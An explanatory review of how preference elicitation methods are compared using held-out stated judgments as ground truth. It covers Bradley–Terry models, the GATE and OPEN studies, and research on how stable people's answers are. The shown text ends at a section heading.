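# Stated Preferences as Ground Truth for Comparing Preference Elicitation Methods

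## What is being tested when a preference elicitation method is evaluated?

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to learn what they want, usually so that a computer system can choose or recommend things for them. Suppose a news service is comparing two methods. One shows a reader two articles at a time and records which the reader would rather open. In the other, a language model chats with the reader, asking open questions about their interests and what they skip in a newspaper. Similar readers spend five minutes with one method or the other. The first method produces a list of choices and the second produces a transcript, and someone at the service must decide which method revealed more about what readers want.

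Preference elicitation methods can produce records in different forms, such as a list or a transcript, which cannot be compared directly. The usual solution is to compare how well a model can predict people's preferences from each record. For example, a model that has seen only the record predicts which new articles a reader would like, and the reader judges the same articles. The method whose predictions match its readers' judgments more often is considered better. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to compare several ways of questioning people. The approach treats readers' later judgments as the truth about their preferences, although those judgments are also only answers to questions.

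The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one thing above another. Liking the crossword better than the sports page is a preference, but simply liking the crossword is not. An elicitation method is a procedure for getting information about a person's preferences, including the questions and the rule for choosing them. The elicitation interface is only the form in which the person receives and answers the questions, such as a paired choice, a rating scale, a ranking or a chat. For example, *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compares six interfaces, some based on ratings and some on choices, for steering a text toward its user's taste. A learned preference model is built from the person's answers and predicts which options the person prefers.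 It may be a few fitted numbers or a language model prompted with the transcript.

A stated preference is what a person says they prefer, whether through a hypothetical choice, a rating or a description of their priorities. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from the person's actual choices, such as which articles they open in daily life. A click in an experiment can be either kind, but it is a stated preference if the participant never has to read the article. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, add deep preferences, which would best satisfy a person's deep values and commitments, but set them aside because they are the hardest to elicit.

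### From weights to choices

Much of the work in this area starts from the same piece of mathematics. Describe each option by a list of features, each with a numerical score, and suppose that the person attaches a weight to every feature. The utility of an option x is then the weighted sum

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where x₁ is the option's score on the first feature and w₁ the weight the person gives to that feature. Utility here is a number that represents how the person ranks things. It is not a quantity of pleasure.

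People do not answer like calculators, so a second formula turns a difference in utility into a probability of choice:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It can estimate players' ability from the results of their games. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains the idea that also applies to preferences, which is that the outcome of a game is partly chance, while the ability behind it is fixed. Economists use a close relative called the logit model, and chatbot developers use the same formula to learn from people's comparisons of two responses. When two options have equal utility, each has a 50% probability of being chosen, and a wider gap brings the choice nearer to certainty.

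Suppose two articles are scored from 0 to 1 on depth and on local relevance, and a reader gives depth a weight of 3 and local relevance a weight of 1.

| | Depth | Local relevance | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.6 |
| Article B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.8 |

The difference is 0.8, so the formula gives a 69% chance that the reader picks Article A. Swapping the weights, so that local relevance has a weight of 3 and depth has a weight of 1, changes the difference to −1.6 and lowers the chance to 17%.

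The weighted sum is a strong assumption because it treats each feature's contribution as independent of the others. It cannot represent a reader who wants local news only when it is in-depth.

### Why nobody can check the weights directly

A researcher has to run this calculation backwards, from choices to weights, which is harder because different weights can produce the same choice probabilities. A reader with weights of 1.6 and 0, who does not care about local news at all, has the same utility difference of 0.8 between the two articles as the reader with weights of 3 and 1, and also picks Article A 69% of the time. So does a reader with weights of 4.4 and 2. A better question can help tell these readers apart. If two articles are equally deep and differ by 0.5 in local relevance, the reader with weights of 3 and 1 picks the more local one 62% of the time, while the reader who is indifferent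 to local news picks it 50% of the time. But the researcher sees only individual answers, and needs more than a hundred of them to distinguish 62% from 50% with ordinary statistical confidence.

The problem is worse with realistic options, which differ in far more than two ways. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that small classes influenced the choice and alphabetical order did not, but a standard Bradley–Terry model treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause.

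More data of the same kind cannot solve a further problem, which is that different preferences can produce the same choice probabilities. Doubling the first reader's weights to 6 and 2 raises the chance of picking Article A from 69% to 83% without changing the ranking of the two articles. The reader has only become more consistent, so the size of the weights reflects both how much a person cares and how carefully they answer. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves more generally that any utilities can reproduce any set of choice probabilities exactly, given suitable assumptions about attention and the answers people give by default. In the example, a reader who prefers Article B by a full unit but has a habitual lean of 1.8 toward Article A also picks Article A 69% of the time. Showing the articles in both orders would reveal a lean toward whichever comes first, but not leans that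 vary freely from pair to pair.

Economists met the same problem when they tried to put a money value on things without a market, such as cleaner water in a river. The true value, as Bishop and Boyle (2018), in *Reliability and Validity in Nonmarket Valuation*, define it, is the most that a person could pay for the improvement and be exactly as well off as before. No instrument can read that amount, because indifference is a state of mind. Survey answers and market choices have to serve as proxies. (Some psychologists go further and hold that people construct many preferences at the moment of asking, in which case there may be no settled weights to find.)

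In comparisons of elicitation methods, the proxy is a further set of stated judgments, called the reference answers. Researchers keep these out of the model's training and then treat them as ground truth. An agreement score is any measure of how closely the model's predictions match the reference answers. The term "ground truth" comes from tasks where it fits better because the correct answer doesn't depend on who does the marking, as with a sum. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that preference data are judgments people make under particular instructions and time pressure.

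### Prediction, recovery and benefit

A good agreement score is direct evidence only that a model predicts the person's next answers, though its makers may also conclude that the model has recovered the person's weights or that it serves what the person wants.

All three appear in a study of heart transplant allocation. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people from academic communities to compare hypothetical outcomes of the US system for allocating donor hearts. Each outcome had six features, including the years of life gained per donor, the share of patients on the waiting list who survive a year, and the miles a heart travels. An algorithm chose each pair based on the person's earlier answers and needed about 40 questions per person. Each participant then answered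 ten more questions on random pairs, and the model fitted to that person matched 75.8% of these answers on average. The figure rises to 80.0% when the twelve questions that participants had marked as too close to call are excluded. Guessing would get half of the remaining questions right, so this is a respectable result for prediction.

Recovery is harder to establish. Zilberstein and colleagues assume that each participant has a true set of weights. In their simulations they generated those weights themselves, so they could measure the algorithm's error. They didn't know the true weights of the 26 people, so they used the ten extra answers instead, but different weights can yield the same answers. If the in-depth articles in the news service's collection are always the long ones, a model that puts all the weight on depth will earn the same score as one that puts it all on length. Their predictions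 will differ only when the service publishes something short and deep. This is why *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) limits what comparisons can identify to the range of options they covered.

Good prediction also does not show that people weigh things in the way the model does, because a simple formula can predict the results of a process it does not describe. For the thirteen participants who had written explanations of their choices, Zilberstein and colleagues compared the weighted sum with language models that read the person's answers and explanations. The weighted sum matched 82.3% of the reference answers and the best language model matched 79.2%, a difference of only four answers in 130. That language model was also given the person's fitted weights; without them, the best figure was 73.1%. Zilberstein and colleagues rightly take this as support for the weighted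 sum as a predictive model.

A mediocre score also does not show that a method failed to recover a person's preferences. A model with the first news reader's exact weights would predict Article A and be wrong 31% of the time.

The conclusion about benefit requires even more support. Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 sets of weights, trained an allocation policy to score well under the average, and tested it in a simulation built on records from 2019. The policy achieved 95% of the value possible for a planner with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy, and the paper describes this result as better alignment with human values. But the learned weights were used both to train the policy and to measure its value. If all 26 people had misdescribed what they care about, a policy trained on their misdescriptions could have scored just as well.

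Part of the conclusion holds despite this objection. The new policy does better than the current one on five of the six features and worse only on the distance that hearts travel, so almost anyone who cares mainly about patients would prefer it, whatever their exact weights. But the choice depends on the weights when the alternative is a simpler rule that gives each heart to the patient with the most years of life to gain. That rule reaches 92%. It does slightly better than the new policy on years gained and on the overall transplant rate, but worse on the transplant rates of disadvantaged patients, so an error in the weights could reverse the choice.

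Even if a method finds the correct weights, satisfying the preferences they describe might not improve people's welfare. People sometimes want things because they are misinformed, and they also want things for others. The 26 participants who compared transplant systems were presumably thinking of strangers, so satisfying their preferences need not make their own lives go better. A news reader can also consistently prefer the articles that leave them worse informed.

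### Reliability and validity

Social scientists have long studied the gap between predicting answers and measuring preferences, which they describe in terms of reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is the degree to which it captures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too high every morning is reliable but not valid. Bishop and Boyle use the example of an archer, whose reliability depends on how tightly the arrows cluster and whose validity depends on whether they cluster around the bull's eye. In statistical terms, unreliability is variance and invalidity is bias.

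Researchers can test a scale with a known weight, but they have no independently known preferences with which to test an elicitation method. They therefore look for indirect evidence that the method is valid, and two kinds matter most here.

Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same thing when there is no reason to trust one more than the other. If the paired choices and the chat both suggest that a reader cares mostly about depth, that counts in favour of both, although both could be wrong in the same direction. If they disagree, the disagreement does not show which measure is wrong.

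Criterion validity is agreement with an outside standard that people already have good reason to trust. Economists test hypothetical offers of payment by comparing them with what people pay when real money changes hands. The test is only as good as the standard, and one can question whether a laboratory sale is good enough. Still, the sale involves real payment, which gives it a claim to authority that the hypothetical offer lacks.

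Comparisons of elicitation methods usually resemble criterion tests, with the reference answers as the standard, but those answers lack the authority a criterion needs. They come from the same person who answered the elicitation questions, often minutes later, and may even take the same form as the questions in one of the interfaces under test. Bishop and Boyle class the prediction of held-out answers with convergent validity, which is part of construct validity and concerns whether results relate to one another as theory predicts. On that classification, a high agreement score is evidence that two sets of stated answers fit together, but it cannot detect an error that both sets share. If a reader overstates a taste for serious journalism both in the interview and when judging the test articles, the interview will appear highly accurate.

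## How are agreement scores used to compare elicitation interfaces?

To compare its two methods, the news service could have half of a group of readers make the paired choices and the other half use the chat, then score the model's predictions against each reader's judgments of new articles. It would adopt the chat if the chat group's scores were higher by more than chance would explain.

Most published comparisons follow this outline, but each step involves a decision that can change which interface scores highest. One decision is whether each person should use only one interface. Someone who has just made forty paired choices starts the chat having already thought about their tastes, so researchers usually give different interfaces to different people. Because those groups may differ by chance, researchers need random assignment and enough people to keep the differences small.

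Researchers must also decide whether to give each interface the same number of questions or the same amount of time. *ProCompNav* (2026), which tests a system that asks questions to work out which object a user means, reports a median response time of 9.25 seconds for open-ended questions and 2.69 seconds for questions with two possible answers. At those speeds, an open-ended interface would take more than three times as much of the user's time to ask the same number of questions. The gap is probably wider in an interview about tastes, where answers are likely to be longer than in that experiment, in which most open-ended answers were three words or shorter. Fixing the time is fairer if the goal is to save the user's time.

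The record also has to be in a form the model can use. A researcher can fit a weighted sum of features to paired choices but not to a transcript, while a language model can take both as input. Using one language model for every interface may favor interfaces that produce text, but if each interface gets its own model, a difference in scores may come from the models rather than the interfaces.

Everyone then judges the same unseen items, so no group gets an easier test. The set is usually small because each participant has to judge every item.

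### GATE

Li and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of this kind to test generative active task elicitation (GATE), their name for methods in which a language model writes the questions. They describe a good method as one that predicts accurately and requires little effort from the user. They held effort fixed at five minutes so that only accuracy would vary.

Three of their six methods were forms of GATE. In these, the language model invented examples for the person to accept or reject, asked general yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended questions such as what hobbies the person enjoys and why. In a fourth method, people wrote a paragraph describing their preferences, which served as a prompt. In the other two, people labelled real news articles. One method chose the articles at random, and the other rotated through 15 clusters of similar articles.

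The experiment had 388 participants and covered three domains. Each combination of method and domain had roughly 20 to 30 people.

| Domain | Participants | Test items | What the person judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| News recommendation | 183 | 16 articles | Whether they would like to read it |
| Moral reasoning | 121 | 28 scenarios | Whether stealing a loaf of bread would be permissible |
| Email validation | 84 | 54 addresses | Whether it looks like a well-formed address |

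Li and colleagues tested the two labelling methods only in the news domain because they had no ready pool of examples for the other domains. The email task is an unusual test of preference because an official standard for email addresses exists. They included it because a system sometimes needs to learn what a user believes about a task. The reference answer was still whatever the participant said.

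OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the GATE questions and made the predictions for all six methods. It read a participant's transcript and one test item, then gave a probability that the participant would say yes. The score, called p(correct), is the probability the model gave to the answer the participant actually chose. If the model gives an article an 80% chance of a yes, it scores 0.8 when the participant says yes and 0.2 when the participant says no. Li and colleagues had first tried asking for yes-or-no predictions, but the model tended to give the same answer for the whole test. However, p(correct) rewards exaggerated confidence. The researchers then subtracted the score GPT-4 achieved before any questioning, so a positive result means the participant's answers improved the predictions.

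Open-ended questions had their clearest success in news recommendation, where they scored significantly higher than written prompts and both kinds of article labelling. In moral reasoning they only matched written prompts.

Open-ended questions also beat written prompts in the email domain, but this does not show that they helped the model. Written prompts did slightly worse there than no questioning at all, perhaps by chance and perhaps because people described their own rules badly. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk and later accepted one ending in .edu. Open-ended questions did not improve significantly on no questioning either. Among the GATE methods, only the invented examples did.

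The 2023 preprint by Li and colleagues also reports that GATE methods as a group beat written prompts in six of ten settings by final score, and in seven of ten by a score that rewards speed as well. Yes-or-no questions beat written prompts in every setting, although the difference in moral reasoning could have been due to chance. These results are better evidence for letting a language model ask questions than for any particular type of question.

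The reference answers were not fully separate from the questioning. Participants could look back at their transcripts while judging the test items. Li and colleagues told them not to follow the transcript where it conflicted with their intuition, but could not check whether they obeyed. (A comparison of average answers found no sign that the interviews had shifted people's preferences.)

Li and colleagues also ran the same transcripts through a later model, GPT-4o. Open-ended questions still performed best in news recommendation but lagged in email validation, which the researchers attribute to GPT-4o being more easily misled by stray answers. When GPT-4's interviewer asked one participant whether an address should contain at least one full stop after the @ sign, the participant said no, but then accepted an address that had one. GPT-4o, unlike GPT-4, had predicted a rejection. Li and colleagues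 call the first answer noisy, though the two answers are consistent if the participant meant that the full stop was optional.

The two analyses used the same people, questions and answers, and differed only in the predictor. An agreement score therefore describes an interface together with a particular model. Both models are now old, and the ranking of the interfaces could easily differ with a current one.

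### Rewarding speed

A method that learns most of a user's preferences in the first minute is more useful than one that takes five minutes, because users may not stay that long. Li and colleagues therefore calculate the gain in p(correct) after each minute and measure the area under the curve.

Suppose that two methods both gain 0.10 by the end. One makes the whole gain in the first minute and the other improves steadily. Adding up the gains at each minute gives a simple version of the area:

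| | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Minute 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain at once | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Steady gain | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The final scores are equal, but the faster method gets a much higher total. Its total can be higher even when its final score is lower. A steady method that reaches 0.16 by minute five has a total of only 0.48, which is less than that of the method that stopped at 0.10. Ranking methods by their totals suits an app whose users might leave at any moment, but not a service that asks its questions once and relies on the answers for years.

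This affects how to read GATE's results, because the main comparisons use the area. Li and colleagues also report p(correct) at the end of the five minutes, when the GATE methods generally still score higher, but often not significantly. They conclude that GATE learns quickly and then levels off. That is plausible, but groups of 20 to 30 people are too small to show that the methods end with equal scores. The timing also favored GATE in one respect, because the researchers subtracted the time GPT-4 took to respond, which a real user would have to wait through, and carried the last score forward to the five-minute mark.

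### OPEN and the choice of predictor

Some of the same researchers later asked whether a language model is good at choosing which question to ask. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) present OPEN, a system in which a statistical model chooses the questions and a language model phrases them.

The language model first lists ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. OPEN then generates many possible sets of weights for those features, each representing preferences the user might have. It evaluates every question that compares two features with another two, and picks the one whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the user's weights. The language model rewrites this as an ordinary question with two sample articles. After the user answers, OPEN raises the probability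 of the sets of weights that made that answer likely.

The earlier example of Articles A and B illustrates the calculation. Suppose the system initially assigns equal probability to the user being either of two readers. The first picks Article A 69% of the time, and the second, whose weights are reversed, picks it 17% of the time. If the user picks Article A, the probability that they are the first reader rises from 50% to about 80%, because 0.69 is about four times 0.17. If they pick Article B, it falls to 27%.

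Statisticians measure the remaining uncertainty as entropy, which is 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. Here the question lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.79 on average, so its expected information gain is 0.21 bits. A question that both readers would answer the same way has a gain of zero.

Handa and colleagues kept GATE's two stages in their test. People answered questions for five minutes, then chose one *New York Times* article from each of 15 pairs, based on headlines and opening lines. Each condition had between 39 and 48 people. The measure, time-integrated delta accuracy, is again the area under a curve, but this curve tracks the change in the share of pairs predicted correctly.

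The researchers varied the questions and the predictor separately, which makes it possible to see how much depends on each.

| Questions | Language model predicts | OPEN's weighted sum predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, by the language model | Far ahead of both kinds of pair | Not possible |
| Pairs chosen by OPEN | Behind open-ended questions | Highest score overall |
| Pairs chosen by the language model | Behind open-ended questions | Behind OPEN's pairs |

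Open-ended questions look much better than paired choices when the language model is the only predictor, but the ranking reverses when each interface is given the best predictor available for it. The second comparison is more useful to the news service, which will deploy a complete system. But it can't show that people reveal more about themselves through paired choices, because the better predictor was never applied to the open-ended answers.

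Another condition comes closer to isolating the interface. OPEN chose the questions and made the predictions as before, but people saw only the lists of features and had to work out what each option meant. The scores fell significantly, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused". Only the presentation had changed, so the drop is good evidence that presentation matters. It doesn't show whether the drop came from removing the plain wording or the sample articles.

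### More people or more judgments

Experiments of this size can detect only fairly large differences. Suppose a model predicts every reader's choices correctly 70% of the time. On a test of 15 pairs, chance alone gives individual scores a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Averaging over 40 people reduces this to about 2 points. Two groups of 40 would then have to differ by about 5 points for the difference to be statistically significant, and by more if some readers are harder to predict than others.

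Wojtowicz and colleagues recruited many more people, 450 for a study of moral dilemmas and 449 for one of films. They randomly assigned each person to one of three interfaces. One collected only choices, and the other two also showed people what the model inferred from each choice and let them correct it. The main comparisons are between two models fitted to the same person's answers, so differences in how predictable people are matter much less.

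Each person made 20 choices. The researchers trained the model on 19 of them to predict the one left out, and repeated this for every choice, so they didn't need a separate test. But the reference answers come from the same interface as the training data, so the score doesn't directly measure how well the model would predict answers given in another form.

For people who only made choices, one model used ten features that a language model had identified as relevant to the domain, and the other used ten random combinations of the available data. The relevant features raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. The interface was the same for both models, so these gains came entirely from the modelling. They are larger than the 5 points that would separate two interfaces in the earlier calculation, so when interfaces are compared using different models, a difference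 in accuracy may come from the models instead of the interfaces.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of choices instead of minutes. Corrections helped most when the model had seen few choices. But a choice followed by three corrections still counts as one choice, even though it presumably takes longer than a choice alone.

Other researchers have collected more judgments from each person. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), 20 people each compared the same 600 pairs of computer-generated mobile screens, for a total of 12,000 judgments. Setting aside 100 of those pairs as a test would reduce the spread due to luck in one person's score from 12 points to less than 5. Researchers could then start to study which people a method works for, and not only whether it works on average. But 20 people are a small sample of the public, and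 few users of an ordinary product would make hundreds of comparisons.

Recent comparisons also cover a wider range of interfaces. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, written in 2022 but published in 2026, divided 360 people among six interfaces for judging text summaries and adjusted images. It recommends showing several options at once and letting people both rank them and indicate how far apart they are. Some developers don't recruit people at all. *TO-GATE* (2025), for example, trained and tested its questioning method on users simulated by language models.

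### Whose judgment serves as the reference

The studies described so far all use a person's judgments of particular items as the reference answers. Other studies use a profile that people give of themselves or an outsider's opinion of what they want.

In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) asked 14 people to rate their own tastes from 1 to 10 on scales such as budget to luxury, and treated these ratings as ground truth. Each person then used four chatbots for tasks such as choosing gifts and planning a holiday. One chatbot responded only to typed requests, and another added a slider for the relevant taste. A third was first calibrated by having people choose between sample replies, and a fourth adjusted itself according to people's comments. The researchers scored each reply by whether its wording was closer to online reviews of, for example, expensive places or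 cheap ones.

These scores correlated with people's self-ratings at 0.11 for typed requests, 0.26 for the self-adjusting chatbot, 0.46 for the slider and 0.59 for calibration. The slider had an advantage because people used it to give almost the same information, in almost the same form, as in their self-ratings.

The setting that calibration produced had almost no correlation (0.04) with the tastes expressed in the chatbot's replies, so it probably doesn't explain the close match with people's self-ratings. One participant had to keep asking for luxury gifts because calibration had mistakenly settled on budget ones. The match may come more from such corrections than from the calibration itself.

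The evidence is also weaker than the reported p-values suggest. Bo and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for calibration, but a correlation of 0.59 across 14 people would have a p-value of about 0.03. The analysis must therefore have treated several replies to each person as independent observations, which they are not. Bo and colleagues themselves recommend larger studies.

A self-reported profile is quick to collect and covers a whole domain in a few numbers. But it depends on people knowing how their tastes work in general, which is harder than judging one article. Handa and colleagues asked participants to rank OPEN's ten features by importance, and these rankings predicted the participants' choices poorly. If a person's profile conflicts with their choices, a chatbot that matches the profile could still recommend the wrong gifts.

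With outside raters, the person doesn't have to answer any more questions. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) used outside raters in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* to study a completed survey about energy policy in a Dutch municipality. Residents had divided 100 points among six policies, and many had written reasons for their choices. The researchers compared ways of using the points, the reasons or both to estimate how each resident ranked five values, such as cost-effectiveness and self-determination.

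Two evaluators read residents' points and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each resident, or whether the two mattered equally. They agreed on 122 of the 269 comparisons that both made, or 45%. The study reports a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.247. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 27% of comparisons. On the 55% where the evaluators disagreed, at least one of them must have been wrong about the resident.

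Liscio and colleagues then focused on the comparisons where the evaluators agreed. In these, a method that combined points and reasons matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as one that used points alone. Dropping the disputed cases probably leaves the residents who explained themselves most clearly, which favours methods that use explanations. The evaluators had also read those explanations, so the result shows that the combined method's output is closer to a human reader's interpretation, but not that this interpretation is correct. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that consulting the participants themselves would be the most effective approach.

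### The case for held-out judgments

Asking people to judge unseen items has important advantages over these alternatives. The judgments resemble the decisions the finished system will have to make, and they come from the person whose preferences are in question. The second advantage matters because people differ. In GATE's tests, answers to the average question had an entropy of 0.77 bits, about the same as a 77–23 split. No single answer key would fit everyone, and a model that always predicted the majority view would often be wrong.

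The method is also affordable. GATE's participants earned an average of $12 an hour, so even if each had taken half an hour, paying all 388 would have cost about $2,300. Tests against real behaviour usually need a working product or weeks of observation.

Seeing specific items also helps people notice gaps in their own descriptions. Li and colleagues asked participants to rate how well their written prompts covered their preferences, on a scale from 1 to 7, before and after seeing the test items. The average fell from 5.3 to 3.9 in news recommendation and from 5.4 to 4.8 in moral reasoning. The first ratings alone would have overstated how well the prompts covered participants' preferences.

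Other researchers can repeat the procedure with new people, or reuse the saved transcripts and answers to test a new model, as Li and colleagues did with GPT-4o. However, reusing the answers doesn't test whether the same people would give them again.

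## How consistent are people's answers, and how does inconsistency change the score?

If the news service asked its readers to judge the test articles again a week later, some would reverse some of their judgments. A model that is right about a reader can therefore be marked wrong because the reader answered differently on the day of the test. The effect on the score depends on how often people change their answers and why.

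### The same kidney patients, up to twenty times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and participants could complete up to ten sessions in two weeks. The same six pairs appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two. The researchers varied which patient appeared on the left and the order of the features to make repeated pairs harder to recognise.

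The researchers recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second. Many dropped out, and the results cover only the 19 and 52 who answered at least 300 questions. The researchers also excluded any session in which a participant gave the kidney to someone whose life the transplant would shorten. The people who remained were probably more careful than the average survey respondent.

The researchers designed three of the repeated pairs to be easy and three to be controversial. In one easy pair from Study Two, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and the second 10. The first also had a healthier weight, had a dependent and would be able to work. Almost everyone chose the first. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 10 years, had waited five years and supported an elderly relative. The second would gain 20 years and could work twice as many hours, but had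 waited only three years and had no dependents. Participants split 53 to 47 between these two.

Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the share of a person's answers to a pair that match that person's usual answer.

| Study Two pair | Share of all answers favouring the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
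| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Only one pair in Study One really divided people, and its stability was 89.7%. (The abstract puts instability on controversial cases at around 10–18%, but the tables show about 10–14%.)

Individual people differed widely from these averages. On each controversial pair in Study Two, between 15 and 23 people gave the same answer every time, while three or four had a stability close to 50%, the lowest possible. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. The measure also slightly overstates the stability of the most erratic people. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would have an average stability of about 59%, because whichever answer came up more often would count as their usual one.

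Difficulty seems to explain the changes in people's answers better than haste does. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's choices and used the weights to calculate how strongly that person preferred one patient to the other. Answers were more stable when the preference was stronger, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across the controversial pairs. On all three of these pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual one, with a median of 8 seconds compared with 6, which suggests they weren't rushing.

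### Retests of other judgments

Some of the same researchers later ran a larger study with eight features per patient. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. Each session showed them the same six pairs twice. On average, people departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time. Their answers were most stable on the pairs where seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other.

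If departures are random, a departure rate of 20% means that two answers from the same person differ 32% of the time, because either one could be the exception. Published figures for "instability" can therefore reflect quite different amounts of inconsistency, depending on whether the researchers compared answers with the person's usual answer or with each other.

Judgments of chatbot responses may be less stable, although the evidence is thin. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, where one response in each pair drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again and preferred the same response in 51 of them (68%). Agreement was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The difference is in the expected direction,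 but with so few pairs, one this large would arise by chance about one time in six. Answering "about the same" the second time would also count as a change, so a change was not necessarily a reversal.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets of feedback on language models. In PRISM, where people score chatbot responses, they found 44 cases in which one person scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One participant scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases show how much a person's scores can vary but not how often this happens.

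The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful a request to a chatbot is. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave the maximum rating to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and zero to a differently worded version. But people may have seen a difference in meaning between the two versions, so these ratings are weaker evidence of inconsistency than different answers to an identical question would be.

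Researchers who study recommender systems, which suggest films or products, have known about the problem for longer. In *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) had people rate the same film trailers several times. Only 35% always gave the same ratings, while about half used two different ratings and 15% used three or more.

### Why an answer changes

A person may change an answer because they made a slip, find the two options almost equally good, have changed their mind about the case, or now decide all such cases by a different rule. The news service would want to treat these reasons differently, because a slip gives it no information about the reader, while a reader who has changed their mind has given two correct answers, the first of which is now out of date.

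Wrong clicks were probably rare in the kidney studies. In Study Two, participants were asked to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. Wrong clicks would also have affected the easy pairs as much as the controversial ones, yet people departed from their usual answer on the easy pairs only 1% of the time or less. Misreading is harder to rule out, because someone who misread one number in an easy pair would still see other features favouring the same patient, whereas the same mistake could change their choice in a close case.

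Near-indifference fits the evidence better. It would explain why answers were least stable when a participant rated the two patients as close, and perhaps why people took longer on those pairs. The correlation Boerstler and colleagues report may be partly circular, because they seem to have estimated each person's weights from all of that person's answers, including the unstable ones. Keswani and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the weights from pairs that were not repeated, and still found less stability in close cases.

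The Bradley–Terry model predicts such changes even when a person's weights stay the same. The reader who picks Article A over Article B 69% of the time would give the same answer on two occasions only 57% of the time. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, a person's way of deciding can be perfectly consistent even when their answers are not. They add that close cases reveal the most about where a person's preferences switch from one option to the other. A method that looks for informative questions may therefore collect some of the least stable answers.

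A participant who chose the first patient in five sessions and the second in the next five has probably changed their mind, while one who alternated between the two for ten sessions probably has not. Both would have a stability score of 50%, because stability doesn't depend on the order of the answers.

If a person adopts a new decision rule, many of their answers should change together, including answers to questions that researchers asked only once. To test for this, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In Study Two, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of different people. The researchers also simulated choosers who always followed a fixed set of rules, and models of these choosers agreed on 88.6% of pairs.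 They interpret the lower agreement for real people as evidence that people changed their decision rules between sessions.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the invented choosers never made mistakes or hesitated. A real person who followed a fixed rule but occasionally flipped an answer would also give each session's model noisier data, so the models would agree less. A better baseline would be an invented chooser with the same flip rate as the participants.

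Keswani and colleagues offer a stronger reason to think that rules change. Agreement between two sessions' models was lower when the sessions were further apart in time, which random flips alone would not cause, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). They also found that many participants, especially those with stable answers, relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. This could mean that people had worked out what mattered to them, or that they had tired and started to skip details. The later answers are a better reference than the earlier ones if people were learning, but a worse one if they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to tell which happened from the choices alone.

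People whose answers and models were both relatively unstable were the hardest to predict. A model trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for people who were stable in both respects. Some of that gap exists because this group's preferences were harder to learn. But some of it would remain even if the model had learned them perfectly, because the researchers scored its predictions against unstable answers.

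### What flips do to a score

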